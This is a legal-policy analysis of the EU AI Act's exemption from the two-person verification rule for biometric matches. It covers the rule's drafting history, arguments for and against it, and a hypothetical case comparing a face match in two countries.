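The French draft of January 2022 had no exemption from the two-person check. In October, Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that the latest text "extends the exemption to the four-eye principle", a common name for checks by two people. That could mean that the Czech Presidency had just created the exemption or had widened an earlier version. Either way, the exemption entered the Council's text between January and October 2022.

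The Council's covering note of November 2022 mentions several changes for law enforcement, meant to ensure an "appropriate level of flexibility" in the use of high-risk systems, subject to safeguards. The note does not mention paragraph 5, but the exemption there resembles others in the Council's text. Police, border and asylum authorities did not have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and law enforcement authorities did not have to share sensitive operational data when reporting problems to a provider.

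The final recital 73 has an extra sentence on the exemption, which refers to the "specificities" of the four areas without a description of what those specificities are.

### For and against the exemption

The best practical argument for an exemption is the breadth of the rule, which forbids any "action or decision" based on an unconfirmed match. Suppose a search of station footage suggests that a missing six-year-old has boarded a train with a stranger. Taken literally, paragraph 5 would prevent the police from sending a patrol to the next station until a second trained person had confirmed the match. A small border post may have only one such person on duty at night. Some mistakes also do the person concerned very little harm, such as a false match that leads only to a second look at a passport.

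These examples justify a narrow exemption. Lawmakers could have let the police act at once in an emergency and obtain the second confirmation within an hour, or they could have exempted minor steps and kept the rule for arrests. The final Act has a rule like the first for permitted live identification, which police may start without prior authorisation in urgent cases if they request it within 24 hours. The exemption in paragraph 5 has no comparable limit. A national law could waive the second check on the ground that it is disproportionate, even for an arrest that officers have planned for a week.

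The Council's own recitals supply a good argument against the exemption. Recital 38 refers to a "significant degree of power imbalance" when police use certain AI systems, and to the risk of arrest and loss of liberty. Recital 39 describes people in migration and asylum procedures as often particularly vulnerable. On that reasoning, the second check matters most in the areas where the Council allowed governments to remove it. Police in an exempting country may not need a second person to confirm a match before they detain someone, even though a supermarket would need one before turning a customer away.

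The exemption also fits poorly with the Act's aim of one set of rules for the whole market. A company that sells the same face recognition system in several countries may have to build in a feature that requires two people to confirm a match, then let some customers switch it off.

Critics mostly focused on broader issues than paragraph 5. In June 2021, before the exemption existed, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection bodies, called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by civil society groups, wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights* reported that, after the trilogue, the member of Parliament Svenja Hahn called the final text an "attack on civil rights" because of its rules on facial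 recognition. The exemption may have attracted so little public debate because people who wanted to ban the technology had little reason to argue about how many officers should check its results.

### The trilogue

Before the trilogue, Parliament had voted for a total ban on live biometric identification in public spaces, while governments wanted allowances for law enforcement. During the talks, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, relying on the news site Euractiv, reported that Parliament was seriously considering limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The final Act allows live use in a few situations.

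No published account explains how the exemption in paragraph 5 survived. Once Parliament had accepted that police could use biometric identification live, waiving the second reviewer may have seemed a minor concession. This is an inference, and the negotiators may equally have settled the exemption on its own.

Two other rules limit police even under an exemption. Article 5 forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based solely on the output of live identification, and Article 26 does the same for police searches of recordings. Neither rule sets a number of reviewers, and police could argue that a decision is not based "solely" on the output if an officer glanced at the two photographs and agreed. But data protection authorities have treated such token reviews as insufficient under the GDPR, and a court could take the same view here.

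Article 26 also requires the police to get authorisation from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, when they search recordings for a particular suspect. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it when they first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, so the requirement often won't apply when police are trying to identify an unknown person on CCTV.

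### The same face match in two countries

Suppose a man robs a petrol station in 2031. The police take a still from the security video and search a database of 2 million photographs. The robber is not in the database, but the software returns a 34-year-old plumber as the best match. The officer who ran the search compares the two faces and confirms the match.

In the first country, no law waives the two-person rule, so the software withholds the plumber's name. A trained colleague compares the photographs without knowing the first officer's verdict. She notices that the plumber's ear lobes are attached while the robber's hang free, and she rejects the match. The police are not allowed to act on it, but they can still follow other leads, such as a number plate or a fingerprint on the till. If those led to the plumber, the police could investigate him, because they would not be acting on the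 match.

The second country has a law declaring the two-person rule disproportionate in robbery investigations. The software shows the plumber's name at once, and officers visit his home and question him. They do not need a court's authorisation, because this is the first identification of a potential suspect.

The police need more than the software's output to arrest the plumber. They might rely on the first officer's comparison, or show the plumber's photograph to the cashier, who could pick him out because he looks like the robber. National rules on arrest may require stronger evidence. If they don't, the plumber could spend a night in a cell because of an error that the second officer caught in the first country.

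He might also find it harder to learn what happened. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log who verifies a match "as referred to in Article 14(5)". If a law has waived that verification, it is unclear whether the log must name even the first officer.

A more carefully drafted law could avoid much of this. It could require the second check for suspects but not for tracing missing people and witnesses, or it could let the police act first and require the second confirmation before they detain anyone.

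### National laws so far

As of early December 2026, no member state appears to have passed a law that expressly waives the two-person rule. Governments have had little reason to hurry because the 2026 amendments postponed the rule to December 2027 at the earliest.

The exemption depends on what "Union or national law considers" disproportionate, so a police chief's internal order is probably not enough. But the Act does not specify whether the law must mention the two-person rule. A government might argue that an older statute allowing a single examiner to confirm a match already qualifies. An opponent could reply that a legislature cannot have considered a requirement disproportionate before it existed.

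Laws that waive the second check may be hard to find, because paragraph 5 does not require member states to notify the Commission of them. A government could include the waiver in one clause of a long police bill. By contrast, a member state that permits live identification by police must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them.
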